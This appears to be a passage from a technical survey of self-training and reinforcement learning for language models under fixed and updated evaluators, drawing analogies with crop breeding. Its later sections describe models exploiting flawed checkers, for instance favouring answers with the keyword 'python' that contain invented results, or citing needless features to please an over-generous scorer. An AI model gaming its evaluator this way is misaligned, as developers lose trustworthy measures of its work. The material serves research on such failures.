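Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, write out its reasoning before answering. They kept the reasoning if the final answer was correct, retrained the original model on it and repeated this until accuracy stopped rising. The table gives accuracy on held-out questions:

| Test | Original model, shown worked examples | STaR | STaR with hints |
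|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge with five choices | 36.6% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K, school maths | 3.1% | 10.1% | 10.7% |

The GSM8K result took 36 rounds, and the version with hints took ten more. Zelikman and colleagues reported the best result of each run, so the table can't show whether further rounds would have lowered accuracy.

"STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" attributes the plateau to the lack of any training signal from failed problems. Once the model solves no new training problems, it learns nothing new from the next round. To get around this, STaR gives the model the correct answer as a hint when it fails, asks for reasoning that leads to that answer, and then trains the model on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. This raised the share of CommonsenseQA training questions in use from 69.7% to 86.7%.

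The filter also lets through lucky guesses. Suppose a model can work out 40% of five-choice questions and guesses on the rest. It will guess 12% of all questions correctly, so 23% of the solutions that pass will contain worthless reasoning. With two choices per question, the share would be 43%. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more randomly produced more correct answers with wrong reasoning and gave worse models.

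Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, applied a similar loop, ReST-EM, to Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. They drew 32 solutions to each competition problem in the MATH dataset and 64 to each coding problem in APPS, and kept up to ten correct ones per problem. They restarted training from the original model in every round. They left out hints because, in early trials, hints had produced many more solutions that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

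On MATH, the largest model made most of its improvement in the first round. It solved 41.0% of the test problems after the second round and 41.9% after the third. Drawing three times as many solutions from the original model and training once gave only 40.3%, so training on the improved model's solutions helped more than training on extra solutions from the original.

On APPS, nearly all the gain came in the first round. Test accuracy fell in the second, as did accuracy on HumanEval, a separate coding test. The success rate on problems in both training datasets rose linearly, so a developer watching only that rate would have seen no difference between the datasets.

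### The theory of curated retraining

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied a softer kind of filter. Image generators often offer users four pictures, and the ones they choose can end up in the training data of the next model. In the theory, a user sees K candidates and picks each with a probability proportional to w = e^r, where r is the candidate's reward. If the next model copies the chosen candidates exactly, the probability of an output x changes by the rule

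p_next(x) = p(x) × average of [K × w(x) / (w(x) + total w of the K − 1 other candidates)]

The factor can't exceed K, which is the same bound as for best-of-n. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the mean of w rises in each round by at least

((K − 1)/K) × variance of w / highest possible w

The proof assumes that rewards have an upper limit and that the starting model sometimes comes arbitrarily close to it. Under these assumptions, the mean reward approaches that limit and the variance shrinks to zero.

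Suppose outputs are either good, with w = 2, or poor, with w = 1, and users choose between two at a time. If a share p of outputs is good, the rule raises that share by p(1 − p)/3 per round. Starting at 10%, it reaches 13% after one round, 34% after five and 73% after ten. Robertson's limit follows from the same formula, which describes a gene variant under selection, here with an advantage s of one third. The share grows fastest when half the outputs are good and slows again when few poor ones remain.

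The link to the breeder's equation is exact when K is very large. The new probability of each output is then its old probability times w divided by the mean of w, which gives

gain in target = (standard deviation of w / mean of w) × accuracy × standard deviation of target

The first factor is the selection intensity, and accuracy is the correlation between w and the target. A breeder who always keeps the top 20% has a constant intensity of 1.40, no matter how similar the candidates are. Here the intensity also falls, because users choose almost at random among four nearly equal pictures. The theorem guarantees only that the reward will rise, not that the target will.

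To illustrate the theory, Ferbach and colleagues retrained a small image generator for ten rounds. When they rewarded images that a classifier classed as aeroplanes, the generator came to produce only aeroplanes. When they rewarded the classifier's confidence in any of its ten classes, the mix of classes still became increasingly uneven, presumably because the classifier's confidence was higher for some classes than for others.

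Mixing real data into each round of training changes the end point, because the real data keeps pulling the model back. Let λ be the amount of chosen outputs per one part real data. In the example with good and poor outputs, equal parts real data and chosen outputs (λ = 1) would hold the share of good outputs at 14%, whereas without real data it would approach 100%. Ferbach and colleagues proved that if λ is below 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence from the real data never exceeds −log(1 − λ(K − 1)). In the classifier-confidence experiment with λ = ½, the reward rose and then levelled off while the classes stayed about equally common, so a plateau of this kind leaves plenty of variation unused.

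Real data can't easily repair a bad filter. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), an attacker manipulated some of the choices used to filter the data, and a limited amount of real data was not enough to undo the damage.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) models a developer who estimates an unknown quantity, generates data from the estimate, keeps the data that a fixed verifier accepts, and estimates again. If the verifier is biased, the estimate eventually converges to the value built into the verifier rather than the true value, and a stricter verifier changes only the speed of convergence.

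Suppose the true value is 0, the verifier's value is 2, and the model's estimate moves steadily towards the verifier's value. An estimate that starts at 5 improves until its error is 2 and then stays there. An estimate that starts at −5 passes through the true value, so its error falls to 0 and then rises to 2. An estimate that starts at 1 only gets worse. The same filter can therefore make accuracy improve and level off, rise and then fall, or decline immediately, depending on where the model starts.

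Early gains can still be large if the verifier has much more information than the model. Yi and colleagues started with an image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of retraining on its own filtered output, its digits looked about as good as those of a generator trained on all 60,000 images in the dataset, whereas they degenerated when it was retrained without the filter.

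### Recent runs of several rounds

Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, compared filters over five rounds. Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote eight solutions to each GSM8K training problem, and each round continued from the latest model. One filter checked only the final answer. A stricter one also recalculated the arithmetic and looked for contradictions between steps. Accuracy on the GSM8K test problems was:

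| Filter | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Answer and steps | 80.5% | 84.2% | 86.7% | 88.2% | 89.5% | 91.0% |
| Majority answer among the eight | 80.5% | 84.0% | 85.8% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 85.1% |
| None | 80.5% | 82.1% | 81.2% | 78.1% | 75.4% | 73.2% |

The answer-only run peaked in round 3. Repeated tests of the same model differed by one or two points, so the small decline afterwards could be noise, but the five-point gap between this run and the stricter one is too large for noise to explain. On MATH-500, a harder test not used in training, the answer-only run peaked at 47.2% in round 2 and ended at 46.2%, while the stricter run rose from 45.5% to 51.2%.

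In the first round, the stricter filter rejected about 34% of the solutions with correct answers. Zhang calls these lucky guesses, but the checks are crude and some may have been sound. Part of the improvement under every filter may also have come from the models learning to finish in time, since the tests cut answers off at 2,048 tokens and the training solutions were cut off at 1,536.

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) ran two rounds of STaR with a filter that made no mistakes. Qwen3-4B had to find a short program that turned given text inputs into given outputs, and running the program on further examples showed whether it was right. Even with this filter, the second round produced smaller gains than the first. Across four independent runs, the share of tasks solved within eight tries rose by an average of 7.2 and then 1.9 percentage points on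 easier tasks, and by 5.1 and then 2.8 points on harder ones.

The gains can also end after a single round. In *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), a model learned to repair faulty workflows by training on solutions that a fixed checker had accepted. It solved 57 of 128 held-out cases before training, all 128 after the first round and 126 after the second. The loss of two cases was not statistically significant, and the test couldn't have shown further improvement because the model had already solved every case.

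### One try and many tries

Most of these results measure success in one or a few tries. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p per try, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5% of tries. Its average pass@1 is 5%, and its average pass@64 is 96%. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@64 falls to 50%. Later rounds then have no correct solutions to the second problem to select.

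Strozzi's models changed in the same direction:

| Tasks | Original model, 8 tries | After two rounds, 8 tries | Original model, 64 tries | After two rounds, 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 46.0% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Harder | 38.0% | 46.0% | 57.5% | 52.5% |

Varied training data doesn't guarantee a varied model. In all four runs the original model was ahead at 64 tries, even though the number of different correct programs per solved task in the training data had risen from 2.79 to 4.05.

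Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found the same pattern in reinforcement learning with an answer key. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training problems for 20 epochs. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder tests hardly changed (37.3% to 37.7%), but pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at around 72%.

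Unlike exact copying, reinforcement learning changes the proportions among correct solutions, because it samples common ones more often and so reinforces them more. A fall in *entropy*, the average of −log(probability), measures the loss of variety directly. If ten correct solutions are equally common, the entropy is 2.3. If one accounts for 91% and the other nine for 1% each, it is 0.5, although the pass rate is 100% in both cases. Chen and colleagues list this "entropy collapse" among the known problems with such training, but they use pass@k as their own measure.

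The loss of variety can spread to problems the model has never solved. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with drawing the same number of answers from the original models. Reinforcement learning eventually solved fewer of the training questions than sampling did. The trained models also gave less varied answers to the questions they had not solved, where new approaches were most needed.

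In an earlier and broader comparison, *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on everyday knowledge, two mathematics datasets and coding. Single-try accuracy generally rose for four or five rounds, then levelled off or fell slightly. Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K, for example, rose from 41.6% to 53.9%. In further tests on Mistral, the variety of wording, meaning and equations fell steadily. When given up to 64 tries, Mistral's starting version solved nearly all the problems that only the later versions had solved in a single try.

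Wu and colleagues then took models trained on GSM8K and tested them on algebra problems from MATH. Repeated training on correct solutions lowered accuracy on these problems. Training on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions raised accuracy, but mainly on easy problems, so the gap between easy and hard ones widened. STaR-style training can also harm *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes this as a frequent drawback.

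ReST-EM is an exception. Singh and colleagues found that their trained PaLM 2 model beat the original at every number of tries they tested, though the gap was usually largest at a single try. They used few rounds, capped the number of solutions per problem and restarted from the original model each round, any of which may have helped. The training method also matters. In *ProofOptimizer* (2025), a model learned to shorten mathematical proofs. Repeated rounds of training on its best outputs worked better than reinforcement learning when the model had 32 tries, but worse when it had one.

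### New abilities or easier access to old ones

If the original model can already solve a problem within 256 tries, training may only have made a rare solution common. Strozzi calls this amplification and describes Liu and colleagues' work on ProRL as the clearest counterexample. They trained a model for thousands of steps on varied tasks, using a KL penalty to limit its distance from a reference model that they regularly reset. The success rate rose no matter how many tries the model was given, and the model solved problems the original had always failed.

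Strozzi objects that a score of zero may come from too few trials. In the text-program experiment, the model failed all three to five trials on some kinds of task, but solved 5–38% of tasks of the same kinds in a larger sample. Even 256 failures prove little about a single problem, because a model that solves it once in 200 tries on average has a 28% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless think new abilities do appear. Early in training, some problems that the original Qwen model had failed 256 times became solvable, though more became unsolvable. When they trained only on problems that the current model had failed in all eight tries, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests. That rise is better evidence than a list of newly solved problems, because pass@256 reflects losses as well as gains. A method based on this idea raised pass@256 from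 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, but that is a small set of competition problems. The gain was only 0.2 points on one larger test, and there was none on another.

The two sides studied different conditions. Strozzi trained for two rounds on solutions the model had already found, with nothing to encourage exploration, and suggests this may be why no new abilities emerged.

### A changing filter or none

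In 2024 Yuan and colleagues coined the term *self-rewarding language models* for models that judge their own answers. The judge changes with each round of training, so a rising score can mean better answers or a more lenient judge. Results from these methods therefore don't show what happens under a frozen evaluator.

The majority vote in Zhang's experiment is a simple example of a filter that changes with the model. If five of eight solutions share the same wrong answer, the filter keeps all five, and training makes the mistake more common. Even so, filtering by majority vote worked almost as well as filtering by the answer key, probably because the model was already right most of the time. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the theory of Ferbach and colleagues to human users whose tastes also shift with what the model shows them, and finds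 that this changes where the process settles.

Unfiltered training on a model's own outputs resembles genetic drift. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a loop with no real data and no filter ends with a single outcome, just as drift without mutation ends with a single variant of each gene. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), small language models trained this way for ten rounds quickly got worse at predicting text. Splitting the data among four models reduced the damage over the full ten rounds. Such experiments provide little evidence about filtered loops, which can fail for other reasons.

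### Why the gains stopped

Breeders select in the opposite direction to find out why a population has stopped responding. A developer whose self-training loop has stalled can instead change one part of it and see whether progress resumes.

Exhausted variation best explains STaR's plateau on CommonsenseQA. Hints added solutions that the model could not find without them, and accuracy rose by 3.7 points under the same answer check. On GSM8K, hints produced solutions for only 0.5% of the training problems and hardly helped, so that plateau remains unexplained. GPT-J may have been too weak to write useful solutions even when given the answer.

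Strozzi also attributes the shrinking gains to exhausted variation, but the original model could solve 68% of the easier tasks in 64 tries, far more than the trained model solved in eight. Training made some of those solutions rarer. This resembles a breeding population that has lost useful variants by chance more than one that has fixed them all.

Filter error is the most likely cause of the plateau in Zhang's answer-only run, because gains continued under a stricter filter with the same model, problems and number of rounds. But the stricter filter also left fewer solutions to train on, and perhaps easier or shorter ones. A run that discarded a third of the correct solutions at random would help separate these effects. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found diminishing returns as self-generated training data grew, and attributes them to both repetitive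 data and verifier errors.

The training procedure explains most of the loss in Chen and colleagues' experiments. By the end of training, 64% of the training weight was on problems that the model already solved in at least seven of eight tries. With one of the training methods, stopping after 5 epochs instead of 20 raised pass@256 on science and mathematics questions from 77.9% to 79.4%, close to the original model's 80.9%. But it also lowered pass@1 from 38.9% to 36.0%, so the extra training had some benefit.

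The decline on APPS probably has a similar cause. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, because APPS had only 2,342 training problems, compared with 7,500 for MATH. Performance on the training problems rose steadily, which fits overfitting at least as well as it fits the other possibility, that faulty test cases let incorrect programs pass. More training problems generally helped on MATH, though in single runs 4,000 gave a slightly worse result than 2,000.

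## Fixed evaluators that check the target directly

Some evaluators of AI output, like the oil measurements in the Illinois maize, apply a fixed rule directly to each new candidate. A short program can check whether a Rubik's Cube is solved, the rules of chess determine who has won, and a *proof checker* such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof.

If such a rule tests exactly what the developer wants, the proxy and the target are the same, so accuracy is 1 in every round and any plateau must have another cause.

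### Learning from checked answers

Developers call this kind of training *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), repeats these steps:

1. The current model writes a group of answers, often 16, to each problem.
2. The checker gives each answer a score, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
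4. It adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, with a limit on the size of the change.
5. The adjusted model answers the next problems.

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. Each training step is a small round of selection, and a long run has thousands of steps.

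### Curves over long runs

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 7,400 steps. This took 100,000 GPU-hours, meaning hours of work by one graphics processor. They used about 53,000 maths problems and held back 1,000 of them to measure the pass rate. This formula described the curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

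Here C is the computation used so far, R₀ the starting pass rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the computation needed for half of the total gain, and B the steepness. If B is 1, the model makes 50% of its total gain by C_mid, 75% by three times C_mid, and 90% by nine times C_mid.

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000, so the gains were shrinking on schedule. The formula assumes that there is a ceiling, however, so a good fit is only indirect evidence of where it lies. In a comparison of training methods, the best one had an estimated ceiling of 61%, give or take two points. Khatri and colleagues found several ways to move it:

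| Change | Effect on the ceiling |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Rose from 52% to 61% |
| A much larger model | Much higher; it beat the smaller model with a sixth of the training computation |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher, but slower progress at first |
| More problems per step | Higher, but slower progress at first |
| Leaving out problems whose answers all score alike | Higher |
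| Retiring problems once the model solves 90% of attempts | Higher |

None of these changes altered the answer checker, so the lower ceilings came from the model and the training method. Their effects also overlap. When Khatri and colleagues reversed one choice at a time in their final method, most versions reached about the same ceiling.

Some runs have not yet levelled off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths and another on maths and coding. After 200 steps, a curve that levels off fitted the results about as well as one that rises by the same amount with every doubling of computation. When they continued to step 350, the maths run stayed closer to the steadily rising curve, while the mixed run began to level off. They also cite a report by Meta that the training scores of its Muse Spark model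 rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of steps. But training scores can rise without a matching gain on new problems, and 350 steps may cover only the middle of a curve that flattens later.

Scores can also fall during a long run and then recover. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at NVIDIA on maths, code, science, puzzles and following instructions, in eight successive runs totalling about 16,000 GPU-hours. Near the end of the first run, scores on held-out problems became unstable, and when the team continued the run, the score on programming contests dropped sharply. Progress resumed when the team reset the reference model for the KL penalty to a recent version and cleared the optimizer's memory of past updates. Scores later plateaued, then rose again when the team drew 32 answers per problem instead of 16 and did two more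 resets.

The final model beat the starting one by 14.7% on maths, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Some of the gain on puzzles came from learning to put the answer between the required tags, which the starting model had failed to do even on simple arithmetic. The team also changed the evaluator partway through by adding a penalty for answers that never ended.

Much the same team then took a successor model that had levelled off after 3,000 steps and continued its training in two ways. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, report these scores:

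| Answers per problem | Further training | Maths | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 56 hours | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 | 134 hours | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 123 hours | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 | 174 hours | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

All three scores kept rising with 512 answers per problem, but with 16, under the same checkers, progress nearly stopped and the puzzle score slipped. At equal computation, the model trained with 512 answers scored only a third of a percentage point higher across more than 10,000 test problems, though the difference was statistically significant.

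A model can succeed more often in one try and still lose variety, as in self-training. Cheng and colleagues found that most trained models solved more problems than the original model in one try but fewer in 1,024 tries. The main exceptions were on tasks at which the original model rarely succeeded. On one such task, a planning puzzle called BoxNet, the maths-trained Qwen model raised success from 3.8% to 9.9% in one try and from 34% to 51% in 1,024 tries.

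### When every answer scores the same

If all the answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from that problem, even though the checker is perfectly accurate. Breeders had a similar difficulty with the low-oil maize when too little oil remained to measure accurately.

If a model solves a problem with probability p per try, G answers all score alike with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G:

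| Chance of success per try | All 16 answers score alike | All 512 answers score alike |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% | Almost never |
| 10% or 90% | 19% | Almost never |
| 1% or 99% | 85% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 98% | 60% |

This partly explains why 512 answers helped. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the share of answers usable for training rose from 41% to 62%. According to their theory, larger groups also help because they miss fewer correct answers, and an update can take probability away from correct answers that the model happened not to draw.

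*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that, without a KL penalty, the size of an update can't exceed a constant times the standard deviation of the group's scores. For right-or-wrong scoring, this deviation peaks when half the answers succeed and is zero when all or none do. An experiment in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) used only 190 maths problems that a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 tries. The learning signal vanished, leaving little but the KL penalty.

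Unsolved problems may be the more serious loss. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between a model's relative performance during training and the share of problems on which all its answers failed. But a weaker model would fail more problems anyway, so the correlation doesn't show which causes which.

### Searching for better programs

Evolutionary program search also selects repeatedly on a fixed score, but it doesn't train the language model that writes the programs. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. A user supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program and a scoring program. AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs and gives some of the best to a language model, which writes altered versions. AlphaEvolve then runs and scores these, adds the high scorers to the collection and repeats. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to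 Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), it keeps the collection varied with techniques such as evolving separate groups of programs in parallel.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. In most of them, the goal was to find an object with an extreme property, such as a graph with as many edges as possible and no triangles. The programs it wrote usually searched for such an object instead of describing it directly. Each program had a fixed time, for example 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, so one request to the language model could lead to millions of trials that each took little compute.

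AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems and beat it on several. It typically needs thousands of samples from a language model, whereas its predecessor FunSearch used millions. On one test problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but it beat the published result for a few dollars. Runs with only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper one, perhaps because the cheaper model's suggestions added variation.

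The system sometimes fell short of known results. Georgiev and colleagues found that it works best when the score changes smoothly, so that small improvements can lead to larger ones. A score that stays flat until a program is almost perfect provides no basis for choosing among earlier programs, just as a problem that a model never solves provides no training signal in reinforcement learning.

*CodeEvolve* (2025), a later open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used the same approach to search for grids of zeros and ones that have as many ones as possible while avoiding certain patterns. A program can check exactly whether a grid contains any of those patterns.

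### Gaps in exact rules

A scoring rule can be exact but measure the wrong thing. Suppose a curve must stay above zero everywhere, but the scoring program tests it at only 1,000 points. A search can then find a high-scoring curve that dips below zero between those points. Georgiev and colleagues found that the choice of scoring program strongly affects AlphaEvolve's performance. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used the system, reports that they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. In effect, they revised the evaluator between runs, though it stayed fixed within each run.

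Proof checkers leave less room for such errors, but they test only whether a proof establishes the theorem as stated. The formal statement may not match the question the mathematician had in mind, and a correct theorem may interest nobody. For the finite field Kakeya problem, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second AI system proved that it worked, and a third translated the proof into Lean. Lean could certify the result, but people had chosen the problem. AlphaEvolve's construction for the related Nikodym problem inspired a new paper by the mathematician Terence Tao, one of Georgiev's co-authors, though no score in the search measured whether a construction would inspire further work.

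Unit tests run a program on selected inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Each problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, has only three tests, so a program can pass them all and still fail on other inputs. Because the tests are fixed, a wrong program that passes once will pass every time.

The harm in practice may be small. Chuyifei Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same problems with either the original MBPP tests or a much larger set, using five runs of 400 steps for each. On new problems scored with the larger set, the average difference was 0.20 percentage points, and the analysis ruled out a loss of more than about 0.75 points from using the original tests. However, the original tests did reward programs with real bugs, and an exploratory analysis found less improvement on the kinds of problems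 whose original tests had gaps. A larger model or a longer run might exploit those gaps more.

### Frozen rules and correct rankings

If direct checks work because they keep ranking new candidates correctly, an outdated fixed rule should do little harm as long as it still ranks them correctly. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this almost directly. The study used small programs that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as who is asking. A language model had to explain each decision by citing the features responsible. Because there were only 124,416 possible situations, the team could calculate exactly which features mattered and how good each explanation was.

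They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against the exact score and against several fixed but faulty versions of it. Before training, they measured each score's *selection error*, which is how often it rates the worse of two explanations higher, with a tie counted as half an error.

| Fixed checker | Selection error | True score after training (0.731 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
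| Out of date, with one rule missing | About 0.02–0.04 | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Ignores unnecessary features in an explanation | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The outdated checker did no measurable harm, although it scored the final explanations far too low. Training with the checker that did not penalize unnecessary features led the model to cite almost every feature, for instance eight where three decided the outcome. That checker's score approached the maximum while the true score fell. The checker that scored only the decision gave nearly every answer full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. It had the worst selection error but did less damage than the one that allowed unnecessary features, so the damage does not depend only on how well a checker ranks answers.

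All the checkers in this experiment were frozen, so freezing can't explain the differences between them. The order of the results is more reliable than the size of the differences. In ten further runs with different software and models, the over-generous checker always reduced performance, but by only 0.02 to 0.10 points, compared with about 0.22 in the original runs.

The strongest evidence against relying on a good initial ranking comes from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimal numbers, and planted fixed errors in an otherwise exact checker:

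| Planted error | Course of true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers written in a common format | Slower rise to about the normal level |
| Rejects every answer in English | Much slower rise |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Plateau below the normal level |
| Accepts close answers on one side only | Worse, in some cases a collapse |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau below the normal level |
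| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse to nearly zero |

The number of errors a checker made at the start was a poor guide to how training would turn out. A one-sided tolerance accepts fewer wrong answers than a two-sided one, but it pushed the model steadily toward answers that were too high or too low. The checker that rejected English initially failed almost every correct answer, but the models learned to get around it and then improved.

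Egashira and colleagues explain the two keyword results by comparing answers that contain the keyword with the rest. Answers with "Certainly" mostly contained sound arithmetic, so rewarding the word did little direct harm. Answers with "python" tended to contain code that the model could not run, followed by an invented result, so rewarding the word made this behavior more common. If such behavior is rare at first, it tends to disappear before it can do damage.

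A checker therefore has to correctly rank the answers that the model will learn to write, and testing it on the model's current answers can't guarantee that it will. Freezing the checker matters because a model can learn to exploit a consistent error but not a random one.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) studied random errors by reversing all the test results for a group of answers with probability p, drawn afresh each time. The average advantage is then (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, times its correct value, so errors in 20% of groups reduce it to 60% of that value without changing its sign. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way on coding problems ended within one percentage point of one trained without errors, although the uncertainty allows a loss of up to 2.9 points. Errors drawn afresh can do more harm than this. When Arunkumar and colleagues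 randomly misread 15% of the features in each explanation, about 80% of the explanations contained at least one error, and the true score fell to 0.678 and 0.648.

A developer may not notice that a fixed checker has begun to fail. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when the reward rises while correctness falls, and shows that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect the wrong answers a checker accepts. Separate checks of correctness can supply the missing information. In the paper's experiments, checking only some of the answers this way reduced the accepted errors and increased the share of correct answers.

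## Updating the evaluator and preserving variation

The gain in each round depends on the accuracy of the proxy and on how much the candidates still differ in the target. Retraining can restore accuracy, but keeping the candidates different takes other methods. Pook, Tost and Simianer (2025), in *Optimization of recurrent rapid cycle breeding in maize*, simulated both remedies over 30 cycles, using a breeding scheme modelled on the one that Polzer and colleagues ran for three. In each cycle the breeder scored 1,035 plants and kept 30. The table gives the total gain in the performance of crossbred plants, in genetic standard deviations:

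| Marker effects | No outside plants | Outside plants in 20% of matings |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated once | 3.40 | 3.37 |
| Updated with new measurements | 6.80 | 9.34 |

Outside plants brought in new variation, but selection on the frozen score couldn't make use of it. New measurements alone doubled the gain but also used up variation faster, with the genetic standard deviation falling by 87% rather than 74%. Using both gave the best result. The simulation supplied outside plants nearly as good as the programme's own. A real breeder would have to buy such plants or produce them in a second programme.

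With the frozen score, accuracy fell from 0.72 in the first cycle to 0.18 in the thirtieth. The first two cycles brought by far the largest gains. After the fourth cycle, the gain per cycle shrank from about 0.25 standard deviations to 0.02. With new measurements, accuracy averaged about 0.55, even though the results arrived two cycles late.

### Which plants to measure

A breeder can't measure every candidate. Neyhart, Tiede and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Methods of Updating Training Data in Long-Term Genomewide Selection*, simulated 15 cycles of barley breeding, starting from the DNA of 764 real breeding lines. In each cycle they scored 1,000 candidates, kept 100 as parents and measured 150 to add to the training data. They tried choosing the 150 with the highest scores, the 150 with the lowest, half from each end, a random sample, and the most informative set according to each of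 two statistical criteria. For comparison, they also ran the programme without updating the training data.

| Cycles | Without updating | With updating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Accuracy falls fast, but gains keep pace | Accuracy falls; measuring high scorers helps slightly |
| 5 to 8 | Accuracy drops well below the updated versions, and gains level off around cycle 8 | Gains continue |
| 9 to 15 | Almost no further gain | Gains continue but slow down; the choice of lines hardly affects accuracy |

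The highest scorers include the parents of the next cycle, so they carry the same marker-gene associations as the candidates the model will rank. Adding low scorers helped least, but was still much better than adding no new data. Adding the highest scorers, the best option, is also convenient because breeders want to test their most promising lines anyway.

Neyhart and colleagues also compared keeping all the data, up to 2,864 lines, with keeping only the latest 764. The larger set gave slightly better accuracy at first, but by the last cycle the smaller set's accuracy was higher by 0.02 to 0.04. Old records reflect marker-gene associations that recombination has since weakened.

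The schedule of measurements seems to matter less than the number. In Jannink's barley simulation, with all candidates measured every second season, accuracy rose with each new set of measurements and fell in between. Measuring half of the candidates every season gave almost the same gains.

Accuracy declined over the 15 cycles with every updating method, which Neyhart and colleagues attribute mainly to the loss of genetic variance. About 70% of the genes were fixed by the end, which lowered heritability and made each new measurement less informative. *Optimizing self-pollinated crop breeding employing genomic selection* reports accuracy close to zero in its last simulated cycles and cites work on sorghum in which updating slowed the decline but did not prevent it.

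### Retraining reward models

Wolf and colleagues tested retraining the proxy over four rounds, using a 410-million-parameter language model. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judges and defined the target. In each round, the current language model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the large reward model picked the better answer in each pair. The team then trained a new, much smaller proxy on these choices and optimized a language model against it for 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

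In the first round, the true score fell below its starting level once the model had moved about 200 units of KL divergence from the original. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances however the team had combined the data:

| Data used to train the fourth proxy | Number of comparisons | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | Much better than in round one |
| Equal shares from all rounds | 1,000 | Slightly better still |
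| Everything from all rounds | 4,000 | Best |

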